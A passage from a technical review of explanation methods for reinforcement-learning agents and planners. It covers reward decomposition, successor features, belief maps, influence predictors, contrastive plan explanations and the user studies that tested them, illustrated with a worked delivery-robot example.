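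For the robot, removing time from MSX+ leaves an advantage of 0. The disadvantage from slips is greater than 0, so MSX− contains slips. The full explanation is that the saving in time outweighs the risk of slipping. It includes the user's concern only because slips are the sole disadvantage. Suppose the ice also drained the battery, with a penalty of 2 points. The total disadvantage would be 3, the saving in time would still outweigh it, and MSX− would need only one entry. When sets are equally small, Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the one with the larger disadvantage, so MSX− would contain the battery and leave out slips.

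The MSX selects reasons by their size under the agent's reward, so it can omit the outcome the user asked about. Including its bar in every explanation would prevent this.

### Changing the weights

Once the parts are separate, anyone can ask how the same policy would score if one of them counted for more. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, put this in a convenient form. They describe each step by a list of features and write the reward as the features multiplied by a list of weights, w. The successor features ψ of an action are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. The Q-value is then a product of two lists:

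Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

For the ice route, ψ is (1, 4, 0.1), meaning one delivery, four steps and 0.1 slips. The robot's weights are (20, −1, −10), and the dot product is 15. Re-scoring the policy only requires multiplying ψ by new weights. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) uses this property to evaluate a policy under any number of weightings. Engineers can also include features, such as noise, that have a weight of 0 in the agent's reward, so that a user can ask about them later. Records of the outcomes an agent expects serve a similar purpose.

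Suppose the user thinks the penalty for a slip should be 50. The ice route is then worth 20 − 4 − 5 = 11 and the dry route is still worth 12, so re-scoring favours the dry route. A robot trained with the higher penalty would also take the dry route, because neither route involves any further choices.

Later choices can make re-scoring misleading. Suppose the dry route reaches a second fork after 2 steps, where the robot can take either 3 more steps over ice, with a 0.2 chance of a slip, or 6 more steps on dry ground. With a penalty of 10 per slip, the robot would take the ice at the second fork, because the full trip then returns 13 instead of 12. Its Q-values at the first fork are therefore 15 for the ice and 13 for the dry step.

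| | Ice at the first fork | Dry, then ice at the second fork | Dry throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Expected slips | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Return if a slip costs 10 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Return if a slip costs 50 | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Re-scoring with a penalty of 50 changes the Q-values at the first fork to 11 for crossing the ice and 5 for staying on dry ground. A user would conclude that even a robot trained with this penalty would cross the first stretch of ice. But a re-optimised robot would stay on dry ground at both forks and earn 12. The value of 5 is correct only for the existing policy, which crosses the riskier ice at the second fork.

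The RDX is just as misleading here. With the original weights it is (0, +1, +1), so the ice appears better for both time and slips. A user who asked why the robot didn't avoid the ice would learn that choosing the ice leads to fewer slips. That is true if the alternative is to take the dry step and then follow the robot's own policy, but the user meant staying off the ice altogether.

Raising the penalty only makes the error larger. For a penalty of p per slip, the re-scored Q-values are 16 − 0.1p for the ice and 15 − 0.2p for the dry step, so the ice scores higher at every penalty. A re-optimised robot would change its choice at the second fork once p exceeded 15, and at the first fork once p exceeded 40. The objective counterfactual "the robot would have stayed on dry ground if the penalty per slip had been more than 40" is therefore correct, but re-scoring does not produce it.

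Re-scoring at the second fork would correctly favour dry ground there, since with a penalty of 50, dry ground is worth 14 from that point and the ice is worth 7. If an engineer changed the policy at that fork and then evaluated the first fork again, the dry step would be worth 12, more than the ice. Repeating these two steps, evaluation and improvement, is one way to re-optimise. It is quick on a map with two forks but can take a long time in a large environment.

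Barreto and colleagues offer an option that needs less computation when an agent has already learned several policies. Their method re-scores every policy and, for each action, takes the highest value any of them gives. If the robot had also stored a cautious policy that stays on dry ground, the dry step would be worth 12 under that policy and the robot would choose it. They tested the method on 250 navigation tasks in which the rewards for picking up three kinds of object kept changing. Its average return was more than twice that of another method for reusing policies.

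They also prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by choosing from re-scored values instead of re-optimising. If the stored policies are optimal for their own weights and the estimates are exact, the loss is at most:

2 / (1 − γ) × φ_max × (distance from the new weights to the nearest old ones)

Here γ is the discount factor and φ_max is the largest size of the feature list for a single step. The guarantee is useful when the user's weights are close to the agent's, but it quickly becomes too loose as they move apart. With γ = 0.9, raising the slip penalty from 10 to 50 gives a limit on the loss of at least 800 points. The robot's actual loss at the first fork, without discounting, is 1 point.

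### Learning parts that fit the agent's policy

So far the parts have been exact, but agents have to learn them. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that a popular way of learning them produces parts that don't describe what the agent will do.

The hybrid reward architecture, or HRA, trains each part's Q-value as if that part were the whole reward, so it assumes that after each step the agent will take the best action for that part. The agent acts on the sum of these Q-values, even though they may be based on different future actions. At the robot's second fork, the time estimate would be based on taking the ice and the slips estimate on taking dry ground. For the dry step at the first fork, HRA would therefore predict five steps and no slips, though no route has both. The sum is 15, the same as for the ice.

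If the penalty rises slightly, to 11 points per slip, this error makes the robot behave badly. The ice at the first fork is then worth 14.9, but HRA still values the dry step at 15, so the robot would take the dry step, apparently to avoid slipping. At the second fork, the ice would be worth 14.8 and dry ground 14, so the robot would cross the riskier ice, even though the bars had shown the user a safe trip.

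Another method, decomposed SARSA, learns the value of every part using the action the agent actually takes next in training. This keeps the parts consistent with each other. But agents take some random actions in training to explore, and the learned values include the results of those actions, so they describe the exploring agent rather than the one people later use.

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use decomposed Q-learning. After each step, this method finds the action with the highest total Q-value and updates every part as if the agent will take that action. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values for the best policy if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not cover neural networks, although the method worked well with them in the experiments. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement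 Learning Agents* extends decomposition to actor-critic algorithms, in which one component chooses the actions and another estimates their value.

One experiment used a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, small enough for the researchers to calculate the correct value of each part. The errors of decomposed Q-learning and decomposed SARSA fell almost to zero, while those of HRA stayed large. Directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its bars showed that HRA predicted the agent could still get both the treasure and the gold by waiting, whereas collecting the treasure would end the run.

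In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket, the parts included penalties for crashing and using fuel, a bonus for landing, and several shaping rewards, which engineers add to guide learning. The MSX for firing the main engine rather than doing nothing contained mainly the shaping rewards for speed and distance to the landing pad, although Juozapaitis and colleagues had expected crashes to matter most near the ground. They concluded that the real goal had hardly any influence on the agent's decisions.

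But a small bar does not prove that. If the agent does nothing for one step, it may fire the engine on the next and still land safely. The crash part would then be almost the same for both actions, however large the penalty for crashing. The robot's delivery bar at the fork is 0 for a similar reason, even though delivery has the largest weight. A user worried about crashes would need a foil that lasts longer than one step.

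The bars did reveal another error that a total would have hidden. Some HRA estimates were large and positive for parts that could only give penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the training algorithm, which produced small positive values early on and amplified them in later updates.

### What 124 people learned from the bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a strategy game for *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The agent controls a tank that must attack one of the four objects around it. The agent earns points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when the tank or its allies are damaged. After destroying an object, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health.

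The agent's reward has six parts, which cover damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. With four possible targets, showing every part for every target takes 24 bars per decision. The agent learned to estimate the value of each part with decomposed SARSA over 30,000 games.

The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none had studied computer science as their major or taken a course in AI. The researchers compared four groups:

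- The control group saw the game, the agent's actions and the score.
- The rewards group also saw the bars.
- The saliency group saw saliency maps, which highlight the features of the game that most affect the agent's estimates.
- The fourth group saw both bars and maps.

To make the saliency maps, the researchers varied one property of an object at a time, such as its health or whether it was a friend or an enemy, and measured how much the estimates changed.

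Participants went through 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted the agent's target and gave a reason before seeing the agent's action and the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions on four main points: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

The group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), but the groups that saw only one did not. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The corresponding difference for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

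The bars helped participants most in understanding what the agent was trying to achieve. Of the 46 people who wrote that it maximised its score, 36 had seen the bars, as had 9 of the 13 who mentioned future score. About half of all participants saw bars, so 9 out of 13 is weak evidence. The evidence for the saliency maps' main advantage is similarly weak. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps.

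The agent predicted large losses from damage to friendly forts, even for many attacks on enemies. Yet once trained, it seemed never to attack a friend when it had another option. Anderson and colleagues attributed the mismatch to decomposed SARSA, whose estimates reflected the agent's random attacks on friends while exploring. Only 8 people noticed this excessive caution, and all of them had seen the bars.

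This matters when a user asks about harm to allies. The bars accurately show that the agent's estimates include such harm, which helps explain its choices. But the estimates are wrong as a forecast, because the agent no longer takes those random actions. Re-scoring them with a larger weight on allies would also increase the error. To find the user's loss, an engineer would have to count the actual damage in games played by the trained agent.

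The results for predictions were less favourable than those for descriptions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer report on the same experiment, reports no sign that any group improved over the 14 decisions. Groups with bars did better on three maps with enemy tanks, which the agent ignored unless a tank was the only enemy. None of the six parts of the reward refers to tanks, so people could work out from the bars that attacking one was worth little. On one map where the tank's own health may have been the deciding factor, everyone in the rewards group predicted wrongly.

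On three other maps, the control group, which saw no explanations, predicted best and the group that saw both explanations predicted worst. Some people who saw both explanations tried to use everything they had seen, while the control group could rely on simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". On four maps, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly.

People who saw bars often predicted what the next bars would look like and inferred the action from that. The rewards group also referred to what was happening on the map less than any other group did. Anderson and colleagues say it is unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent's actions overall.

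The explanations also took effort. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who had seen bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who had seen only saliency maps. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At every decision, its average time was longer than the control group's plus the extra time each explanation added on its own. However, this group could open four rows of saliency maps while the saliency group had only one, so combining the explanations may not be the only cause.

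### Ranking an agent's priorities

To understand a trade-off, people need some idea of what the agent values most, and later studies tested more directly whether they could tell. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different reward weights for a simulated highway and for Ms. Pacman. Participants compared two parts of the reward at a time and said which one the agent valued more, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, the highway study had 127 participants and the Pacman study had 159.

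Half of the conditions included bars. The researchers also varied whether they selected situations by how much the agent's choice mattered or by how often the situation came up. Bars significantly improved the rankings in both games. Selecting important situations helped only in Pacman, and only for people without bars.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars very well. In Pacman, the advantage came partly from how the correct ranking was determined. An ordinary pill earns the smallest reward, but there are so many that an agent can still get most of its return from them. The weights alone therefore did not settle the ranking, so the researchers worked it out by watching the agents' actions and Q-values, and participants with bars saw the same kind of Q-values.

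These agents also learned their parts with HRA, and Juozapaitis and colleagues found that HRA's parts can misrepresent what will happen after an action. This may do little harm when ranking priorities, since a part with a larger weight still tends to have a larger bar. But success at ranking is not evidence that people could use the bars to judge how often an agent will crash.

Amitai and colleagues compared bars with their own method, COViz, which plays the agent's action and an alternative side by side. In their studies, the alternative was the agent's second-best action. They used three highway agents that earned points for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. The first agent's largest reward was for the right-hand lane, the second's for speed and the third's for changing lanes. Each agent's largest reward was 8 points and its smallest was 1.

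The chart had bars only for the three positive rewards, so a user worried about collisions would have found nothing about them there, even though every agent lost 3 points for a collision. The videos could show a collision if one happened within the seven steps after the alternative action.

In the first study, each person saw all three agents with one kind of explanation. The control group saw video summaries of the agent's behaviour without an alternative. Of 147 people recruited, 115 remained after exclusions. In the second study, 49 people saw each agent with a different kind of explanation. The table gives the share of comparisons that participants got right.

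| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% (27 people) | not tested |
| COViz | 42% (30 people) | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% (31 people) | 48% |
| Both | 64% (27 people) | 63% |

Both explanations together were significantly better than either one alone in each study. The difference between COViz and bars was not significant. The second study always showed the combination last, so practice could have helped people by then. The first study did not have this problem and found almost the same result.

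Each explanation gives information the other lacks. The bars show how much reward the agent expects, and the videos show what happens on the road. When the researchers chose situations by how often they came up, people who saw only one explanation did worse than a coin toss on the less informative situations, while people who saw both still did better than a coin toss.

Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, report the same advantage for Contrastive Highlights, a nearly identical method, in studies of 90 and 50 people. The two papers have such similar designs and numbers that they may share participants, so this result should not count as an independent replication.

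Because COViz changes only one action, the agent can immediately undo the change. In pilot work, some ways of choosing situations produced pairs of nearly identical videos because the car returned to its original path. The researchers suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead, which would more closely match a user's question about a different way of driving.

Participants did not favour the explanation that helped them most. In the second study, 28 of the 49 ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last. One called the combination "too confusing". Participants' confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between explanations in either study.

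## A taxi agent that records the outcomes it expects

Splitting a reward into parts shows the user only the outcomes that engineers named before training. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) describe a method that doesn't require engineers to name outcomes. For each action it could take, their agent learns how often it expects to visit each state and take each action afterwards. They call this record a belief map. One of their agents drives a taxi around a small grid to collect a passenger and take them to a destination. They argue that the agent has to learn the map during training because nobody can work it out later from the Q-values.

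### Two futures behind the same Q-values

The proof uses a small example in which an agent can take either of two paths, each with a Q-value of 2. The Q-values are the same whichever path the agent goes on to take, so they cannot be used to predict its choice.

The same thing can happen to the delivery robot. Suppose the penalty for a slip is 40 points and there is one extra step before the fork. The ice and the dry route are then both worth 12, and the step towards the fork has a Q-value of 11. One robot always breaks the tie by taking the ice, and another by taking the dry route. All their Q-values are identical, but the first robot slips an average of 0.1 times per trip and the second never slips. A method that uses only the Q-values must give the same answer for both robots, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

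Exact ties are rare, and someone who knows how a robot breaks them can tell which action it will take in each state. But they also need to know where those actions lead. Towers and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Someone who sees only these two numbers can't tell that one path has a single large reward and the other has several small ones.

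A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected that a single counterexample shows only that recovery is sometimes impossible, not that it always is. The reviewer was right, since anyone with a floor plan can work out the agent's future in a corridor with only one way to go. The reviewer added that even the weaker result casts doubt on explanations of this kind made after training. A user who receives one cannot tell from the Q-values whether recovery works in their case.

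### Learning the map

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s', where the best next action is a*. Q-learning then changes its estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ Q(s', a*) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. The map H(s, a) is a table with one entry for every pair of a state and an action in the environment. The agent updates it in the same way:

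H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1(s, a) + γ H(s', a*) − H(s, a)]

The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the state-action pair the agent has just visited and 0 everywhere else. It replaces the reward, so the agent adds up visits instead of rewards. Learning the map does not change the Q-values or the agent's behaviour. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as a plug-in for methods that learn values.

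Yau and colleagues also prove that the map is consistent with the Q-values. Multiplying each expected visit by the reward for that state and action, and adding up the results, gives exactly the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, b] × R(x, b)

The sum runs over every state x and action b. The equation holds at the start of training if both tables contain only zeros. It still holds after every update because each update to both tables uses the same step, learning rate and next action a*. This also requires the reward to be the same each time the agent takes a given action in a given state. With neural networks in place of tables, the equation may hold only roughly or not at all.

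The map can be consistent with the Q-values and still be inaccurate. For the robot that slipped on five of its ten training trips over the ice, the map would contain 0.5 slips for the ice. That agrees with the robot's Q-value of 11, but the true figures are 0.1 slips and a Q-value of 15. The error in the map helps explain the robot's choice, because the Q-values behind that choice have the same error.

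The method's main drawback is the size of its maps. The standard taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, so a table of Q-values has 3,000 entries. A full set of maps needs 3,000 entries for each Q-value, or 9 million in total. Towers and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that this kind of method works in complex environments.

Yau and colleagues tested their maps on three standard problems: blackjack, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and a taxi game. A map shows the hands the agent expects to hold after a move in blackjack, or the squares it expects to pass through in the taxi game. Subtracting one map from another gives a contrastive explanation, such as the squares the agent expects to visit after turning left but not after turning right.

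The results show that the maps can be learned, but are weaker evidence that they help anyone. For the pole, the maps from a neural network were blurrier than those from a table, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked whether they showed more than that the agent was doing something reasonable. The paper attributes a bias to the neural network agent, but the same reviewer could not find it in the taxi maps. Another reviewer asked who the explanations were for and what evidence there was that they helped those people.

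### Scoring the map with the user's reward

The map resembles the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) defines it as the expected discounted number of visits to each future state. The successor features described earlier condense this representation by using a short list of features in place of every state.

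An engineer can therefore replace R with the user's reward R' in the sum above. For a robot with accurate estimates, the map for the ice contains 0.1 slips, and R' gives −1 for each slip:

0.1 × (−1) = −0.1

This matches the value calculated earlier for the robot's current policy under R'. It only re-scores, so it has the same limits that appeared at the robot's second fork.

Unlike splitting the reward, recording expected outcomes doesn't require anyone to anticipate the user's question. Suppose a resident complains about noise, which the robot's reward does not include. If the map covers every tile, an engineer can give −1 to each tile beside a bedroom window and calculate how much noise the robot's route causes.

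The answer can be wrong for two reasons. The first is that the map may not contain the outcome. A slip happens by chance between one state and the next, so a map of states and actions records it only if slipping puts the robot in a different state, such as "lying on the ice".

The second is discounting. The map uses the agent's discount factor, but a user who asks how often the robot slips wants a plain count. With a factor of 0.9, a slip on the fourth step counts as 0.729 of a slip. A 0.1 chance of slipping there would appear in the map as 0.073, so the user would hear of about 7 slips in 100 trips instead of 10.

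### If someone can run the agent again

An engineer with a simulator and the trained policy can run a thousand trips over the ice and count the slips. The count is undiscounted and requires no map. The proof does not rule out this approach, since it concerns only what the Q-values contain. The second NeurIPS reviewer asked what the maps offered over simulating the agent's behaviour, "which is a pretty easy thing to do".

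The answer depends on whether the agent learned something false about its environment. For the unlucky robot, the two methods give different results:

| | Ice route, from the map | Ice route, from a simulator | Dry route, from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips per trip | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Return under R | 11 | 15 | 12 |

This robot takes the dry route. The simulator shows that the icy route would have earned 3 points more, which makes the choice look like a mistake but doesn't explain its cause. The map shows that the robot based its estimate on slipping every other trip. But a user who wants to know how often the robot would really slip needs the simulator's figure, because the map's is five times too high.

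In their reply to the reviewers, Yau and colleagues presented a constructed case in which the agent's expectations differed from what would happen, and the map revealed the difference. The reviewer agreed that the problem was probably real but wanted evidence from realistic settings. The conference's meta-review of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* called the mismatch a major assumption that the paper should have stated upfront. For an agent whose expectations are accurate, a simulator gives the same information with less work during training.

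When no simulator exists, more experience in the environment can take its place. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, first trained a taxi agent and then a separate predictor for each of six events: picking up the passenger, dropping them off, refuelling, running out of fuel, getting stuck in traffic and moving. The predictors can learn from trips on which the taxi takes actions it would not normally take, so they can also make predictions for the actions a user asks about.

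Each predictor gives the chance of its event at each future step. This solves the problem with discounting, because an engineer can add up the chances with any discount factor or none. However, predictors trained afterwards learn what happens when the agent follows its policy in the environment, so they do not recover the experience behind its Q-values. For the unlucky robot, enough new trips would bring the estimate close to 0.1, which would no longer explain why the robot is cautious.

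Ruggeri and colleagues' taxi loses 1 point for each move and 100 for running out of fuel, and gains 10 for the pickup and 20 for the drop-off. Each move has a 0.1 chance of leaving the taxi stuck in traffic, which still uses fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors showed a pickup around steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off around steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, the taxi would most likely refuel first and reach the passenger at about step 18 or later. A user who saw only the taxi's first move could not have found this threshold between 9 and 10 units.

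In another situation, the taxi went south, although this gave it about a 0.5 chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east, the foil, would have led it to refuel first. South was better for the agent because it was quicker and avoided the cost of refuelling. The predicted losses from running out of fuel were similar for both directions, so the foil offered little improvement on the measure the user cared about. A taxi trained mainly to avoid running out of fuel might still have done better on that measure than either.

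The researchers compared the predictions with exact values and concluded that they were accurate for all actions. The average errors were tiny, but the largest error in the predicted chance of running out of fuel was about 0.17 for actions the taxi chose and 0.34 for actions it did not choose. The largest error in the predicted chance of a drop-off was 0.44 for actions it did not choose. A foil is always an action the agent did not choose, so a user could occasionally get a badly wrong comparison.

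Towers and colleagues instead train a new agent to imitate a finished Atari agent while also predicting its reward at each of the next steps. The new agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games tested, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout. Training took about seven hours on one graphics processor. The explanation describes the new agent, whose Q-values are close but not identical to the original's. Like the reward bars, it covers only outcomes that the reward includes.

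### A predictor for each source of reward

A full map contains far more than most users could read. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) store much less information. They train one "influence predictor" alongside the agent for each source of reward, such as the goal, a flight of stairs or a dangerous object. The predictors learn from the agent's experience but don't affect what it does.

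When a user asks why the agent did not take another action, the method simulates two runs. One starts with the agent's action and the other with the user's, and the agent then continues both on its own. The user can also specify a longer sequence of actions. The method compares the predictors' values along the two runs and describes the difference in a sentence. In the paper's example, the agent goes down around a wall when the user expected it to go up, and the explanation is that going up would take it close to the stairs.

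The predictors' values are harder to interpret than the sentence suggests. For a source c, the predictor learns:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s', a')

The absolute value turns penalties into positive numbers, so U_c measures the strength of a source's effect, whether good or bad. The maximum is over the predictor's own next action, so for a penalty, U_c is calculated as if the agent will head for the danger.

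Suppose the delivery robot can turn back after one dry step. Ignoring discounting, the slip predictor's value for the ice is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Its value for the dry step is also 1, because it is calculated as if the robot will then turn round and cross the ice. The value falls to 0 only further along the dry route, where the robot can no longer turn back. Averaged over the whole run, slips have less influence on the dry route, so the sentence would be right. But the numbers measure how easily the robot could reach the ice, rather than how often it will slip. The belief map avoids this problem because all its entries are calculated using the same next action, the one the agent prefers.

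In the first of the two experiments, the predictors also discounted future outcomes much more heavily than the agent did, with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.99. A penalty on the fifth step counts for 6% of its size in the predictors but 96% in the agent's values. A distant danger could therefore determine the agent's route but barely appear in the explanation.

Averaging over the run creates another difficulty. If a predictor gives 1 beside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, a 5-step route past one hazard averages 0.2, while a 20-step route past two hazards averages 0.1. The explanation would link the danger to the shorter route, although the longer one passes twice as many hazards.

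Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well the predictors matched the agent by adding the positive ones and subtracting the negative ones. In a grid world, the action with the highest total was the agent's action 72% of the time, and over 90% of the time where the influences were strong. In a more complex game, the actions matched 73% of the time, and the total value differed from the agent's by about 3% on average. These results are limited evidence for the individual influences that users read about, because a total can be right even if its parts are wrong, as happened with the hybrid reward architecture at the robot's fork.

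For a user who has a different reward in mind, the two simulated runs may be more useful than the predictors. An engineer can score both runs with R' and report the difference, even if R' concerns something the agent's reward ignores. If outcomes depend partly on chance, the engineer needs many runs of each kind.

### What participants could predict

The first study with people used the grid world and had 81 participants. An agent had to reach a green square, and shapes of one colour were dangerous. In the first round, after each person predicted the agent's route, the program chose the dangerous shape that would make the prediction wrong. That shape stayed dangerous for two more rounds, and only those two counted towards the results.

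After each round, everyone saw the correct route. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation. One group read a sentence based on the influence predictors, for example that going down would lead past the dangerous blue obstacles. Another saw a heatmap of the agent's values, and the third saw the average Q-value of each route, such as 9.84 for up and 9.66 for down.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
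|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average Q-values | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heatmap | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Only the difference between the influence predictors and no explanation was statistically significant. The sentence also named the dangerous colour, which was what people needed for the next round. The result shows that this information helps, but a designer could have given it without predictors by listing what the reward penalises.

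The second study used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with an agent called Jade that had to make tools and dig for a diamond. It used 15 influence predictors for outcomes such as collecting wood, building a furnace or losing health. To make guessing harder than in the first study, the researchers changed the pictures so that trees looked like rocks and zombies looked like ducks, which prevented people from relying on what they knew about such games.

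Each of the 96 participants predicted one of Jade's choices, saw either an explanation or none, and then answered a question about a later choice. The explanations described what Jade would attend to after each option. For example, after getting wood from a sparse forest, Jade would go on to build a table, but in a dense forest it would attend to its health and avoid zombies.

| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after |
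|---|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 13 of 32 (41%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |
| Agent's values | 9 of 32 (28%) | 9 of 32 (28%) |
| None | 12 of 32 (38%) | 11 of 32 (34%) |

The improvement was statistically significant, and this time the comparison with the agent's values was also clear. People could see from the values, 6.99 for one forest and 5.59 for the other, which option Jade preferred, but they learned nothing they could apply to the next decision.

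However, the researchers defined the correct answer as the option linked to the strongest influence, which favoured the influence predictors because that explanation used the same quantity. Participants also ranked the factors that mattered to Jade after each option in the first scene. People who had seen the influence predictors made much smaller errors (an average squared error of 1.19, against 3.09 with values and 3.63 with no explanation), but their explanation had already listed the most important factors.

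In both studies, the researchers chose the alternative action, and nobody had to say how much more dangerous it was. A user who cares about Jade's safety can learn from the Crafter explanation that the dense forest has zombies, but not how much health Jade would lose there or how much longer Jade would take to reach the diamond by avoiding it. One participant who answered every question correctly still wrote, "I don't know what she chose or what her goal is."

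## A planner that explains its trade-offs to a user with other priorities

The agents described so far learned by trial and error. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) instead uses a planner, a program that receives the complete Markov decision process, including the probability of every outcome, and calculates the best policy before the robot moves. The planner can also calculate the best policy under extra conditions, such as a limit on travel time. The researchers used this to show people which other plans the robot could have followed, and tested whether people could then judge if the robot's plan was best for their own priorities.

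### Costs in familiar units

In the example, a robot drives through a building to a goal. It should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and not intrude on people. Its map shows distances, obstacles, and which areas are public, semi-private or private. At full speed, its chance of hitting an obstacle depends on how dense the obstacles are.

The planner minimises a weighted sum of costs:

C(s, a) = Σ k_i × QA_i(s, a)

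QA stands for "quality attribute", the paper's term for a concern such as travel time. QA_i(s, a) is the expected amount of cost i from taking action a in state s, and k_i is a fixed positive weight. A cost is a negative reward, so this resembles reward decomposition, but the explanations compare whole plans instead of single actions.

The explanations give each cost in its own unit, such as 10 minutes or 0.8 expected collisions. Intrusiveness has no natural unit. The designers give each degree of it a penalty, but the total would mean little to a user. The explanations therefore give the number of places at each degree, for example five where the robot does not intrude and two where it is somewhat intrusive.

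In one of the paper's examples, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would cause 0.4 more collisions on average. The explanation follows a sentence template with the alternative route, what it would improve, what it would worsen, and a statement that the improvement is not worth the deterioration.

If the routes are equally intrusive, the rejection shows that the robot treats a collision as worse than a delay of 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 minutes. A user who thinks a collision is as bad as a 10-minute delay would count 0.4 collisions as 4 minutes, and so would prefer the route that saves 5 minutes. The user can work this out without telling the planner anything, which avoids the difficulty of inferring an alternative reward R' from a one-sentence complaint.

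A user who asks about travel time loses 5 minutes under the agent's plan. Switching to the faster plan would raise the agent's weighted cost by 0.4 × k_collision − 5 × k_time. The template does not include the weights, so the user learns only that the weighted cost would rise, not by how much.

A user learns less from a rejected alternative when it differs from the chosen route on several measures at once. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) gives an example in which the robot's route takes 5 minutes, has 0.2 expected collisions, and is somewhat intrusive, while the alternative takes 4 minutes, has 0.4 expected collisions, and is very intrusive. The robot might have rejected the alternative for its intrusiveness alone, so the user can't tell how it weighs collisions against time. The user can still compare the two routes by their own priorities.

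### Calculating the rejected plans

For each cost, the planner looks for a Pareto-optimal plan that lowers that cost. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is at least as good on every cost and better on at least one. With three costs, the user sees at most three alternatives. If a cost is already as low as possible, the planner reports this to the user.

To find a faster plan, the planner limits the expected travel time to θ, a value below the current plan's. It reduces the weight on time to a small value, leaves the other weights unchanged and minimises the new weighted sum within this limit. The result is the best plan that meets the limit, judged by the robot's weights on the other costs.

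The calculation uses x(s, a), the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s. A belief map contains similar counts, but here the planner solves for them instead of learning them. The limit on time is then:

Σ x(s, a) × QA_time(s, a) ≤ θ

Further conditions ensure that the counts describe a possible trip. For example, the robot must leave every state except the start and the goal as often as it enters it. Yes-or-no variables allow only one action in each state. Without them, the best policy that meets a limit may choose randomly between two routes, as with the delivery robot that could slip at most 0.05 times per trip. Sukkerd and colleagues rule out such policies because the robot makes the trip only once and fixed policies are easier to describe.

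Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem harder. Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues show in *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* that a planner with a full list of states can check in polynomial time whether some randomised policy meets a set of limits. The same question is NP-complete for deterministic policies, so no known method is fast in every case.

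Comparing whole plans avoids the error in the delivery robot's bars, which made the ice look safer than the dry step when there was a second fork. A planner asked for a route with fewer than 0.1 slips would return the one that stays on dry ground throughout. The user would learn that avoiding those 0.1 slips takes 4 more steps.

If the limit θ is only slightly below the current value, the alternative may be almost the same plan. The results that Pareto-optimal policies achieve form the Pareto front. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that deterministic policies at neighbouring corners of this front almost always differ in the action for just one state. A different action at a fork can change the whole route, but elsewhere it may only cause a small detour. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest aiming for a larger improvement and treating θ as a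 soft limit, which the planner can exceed at a penalty.

A larger improvement can keep the user from seeing the plan they would want. Suppose the delivery robot has a third, partly icy route with 5 steps and 0.05 slips, and the user thinks a slip is as bad as 30 steps.

| | Ice | Partly icy | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Expected slips | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Cost to the robot (10 per slip) | 5 | 5.5 | 8 |
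| Cost to the user (30 per slip) | 7 | 6.5 | 8 |

If the explanation includes only the dry route, the user will compare 7 with 8 and wrongly conclude that the robot's plan is the best available. One better alternative is enough to show that a plan isn't the best for the user, but a plan that beats a few alternatives may still be worse than one the explanation left out.

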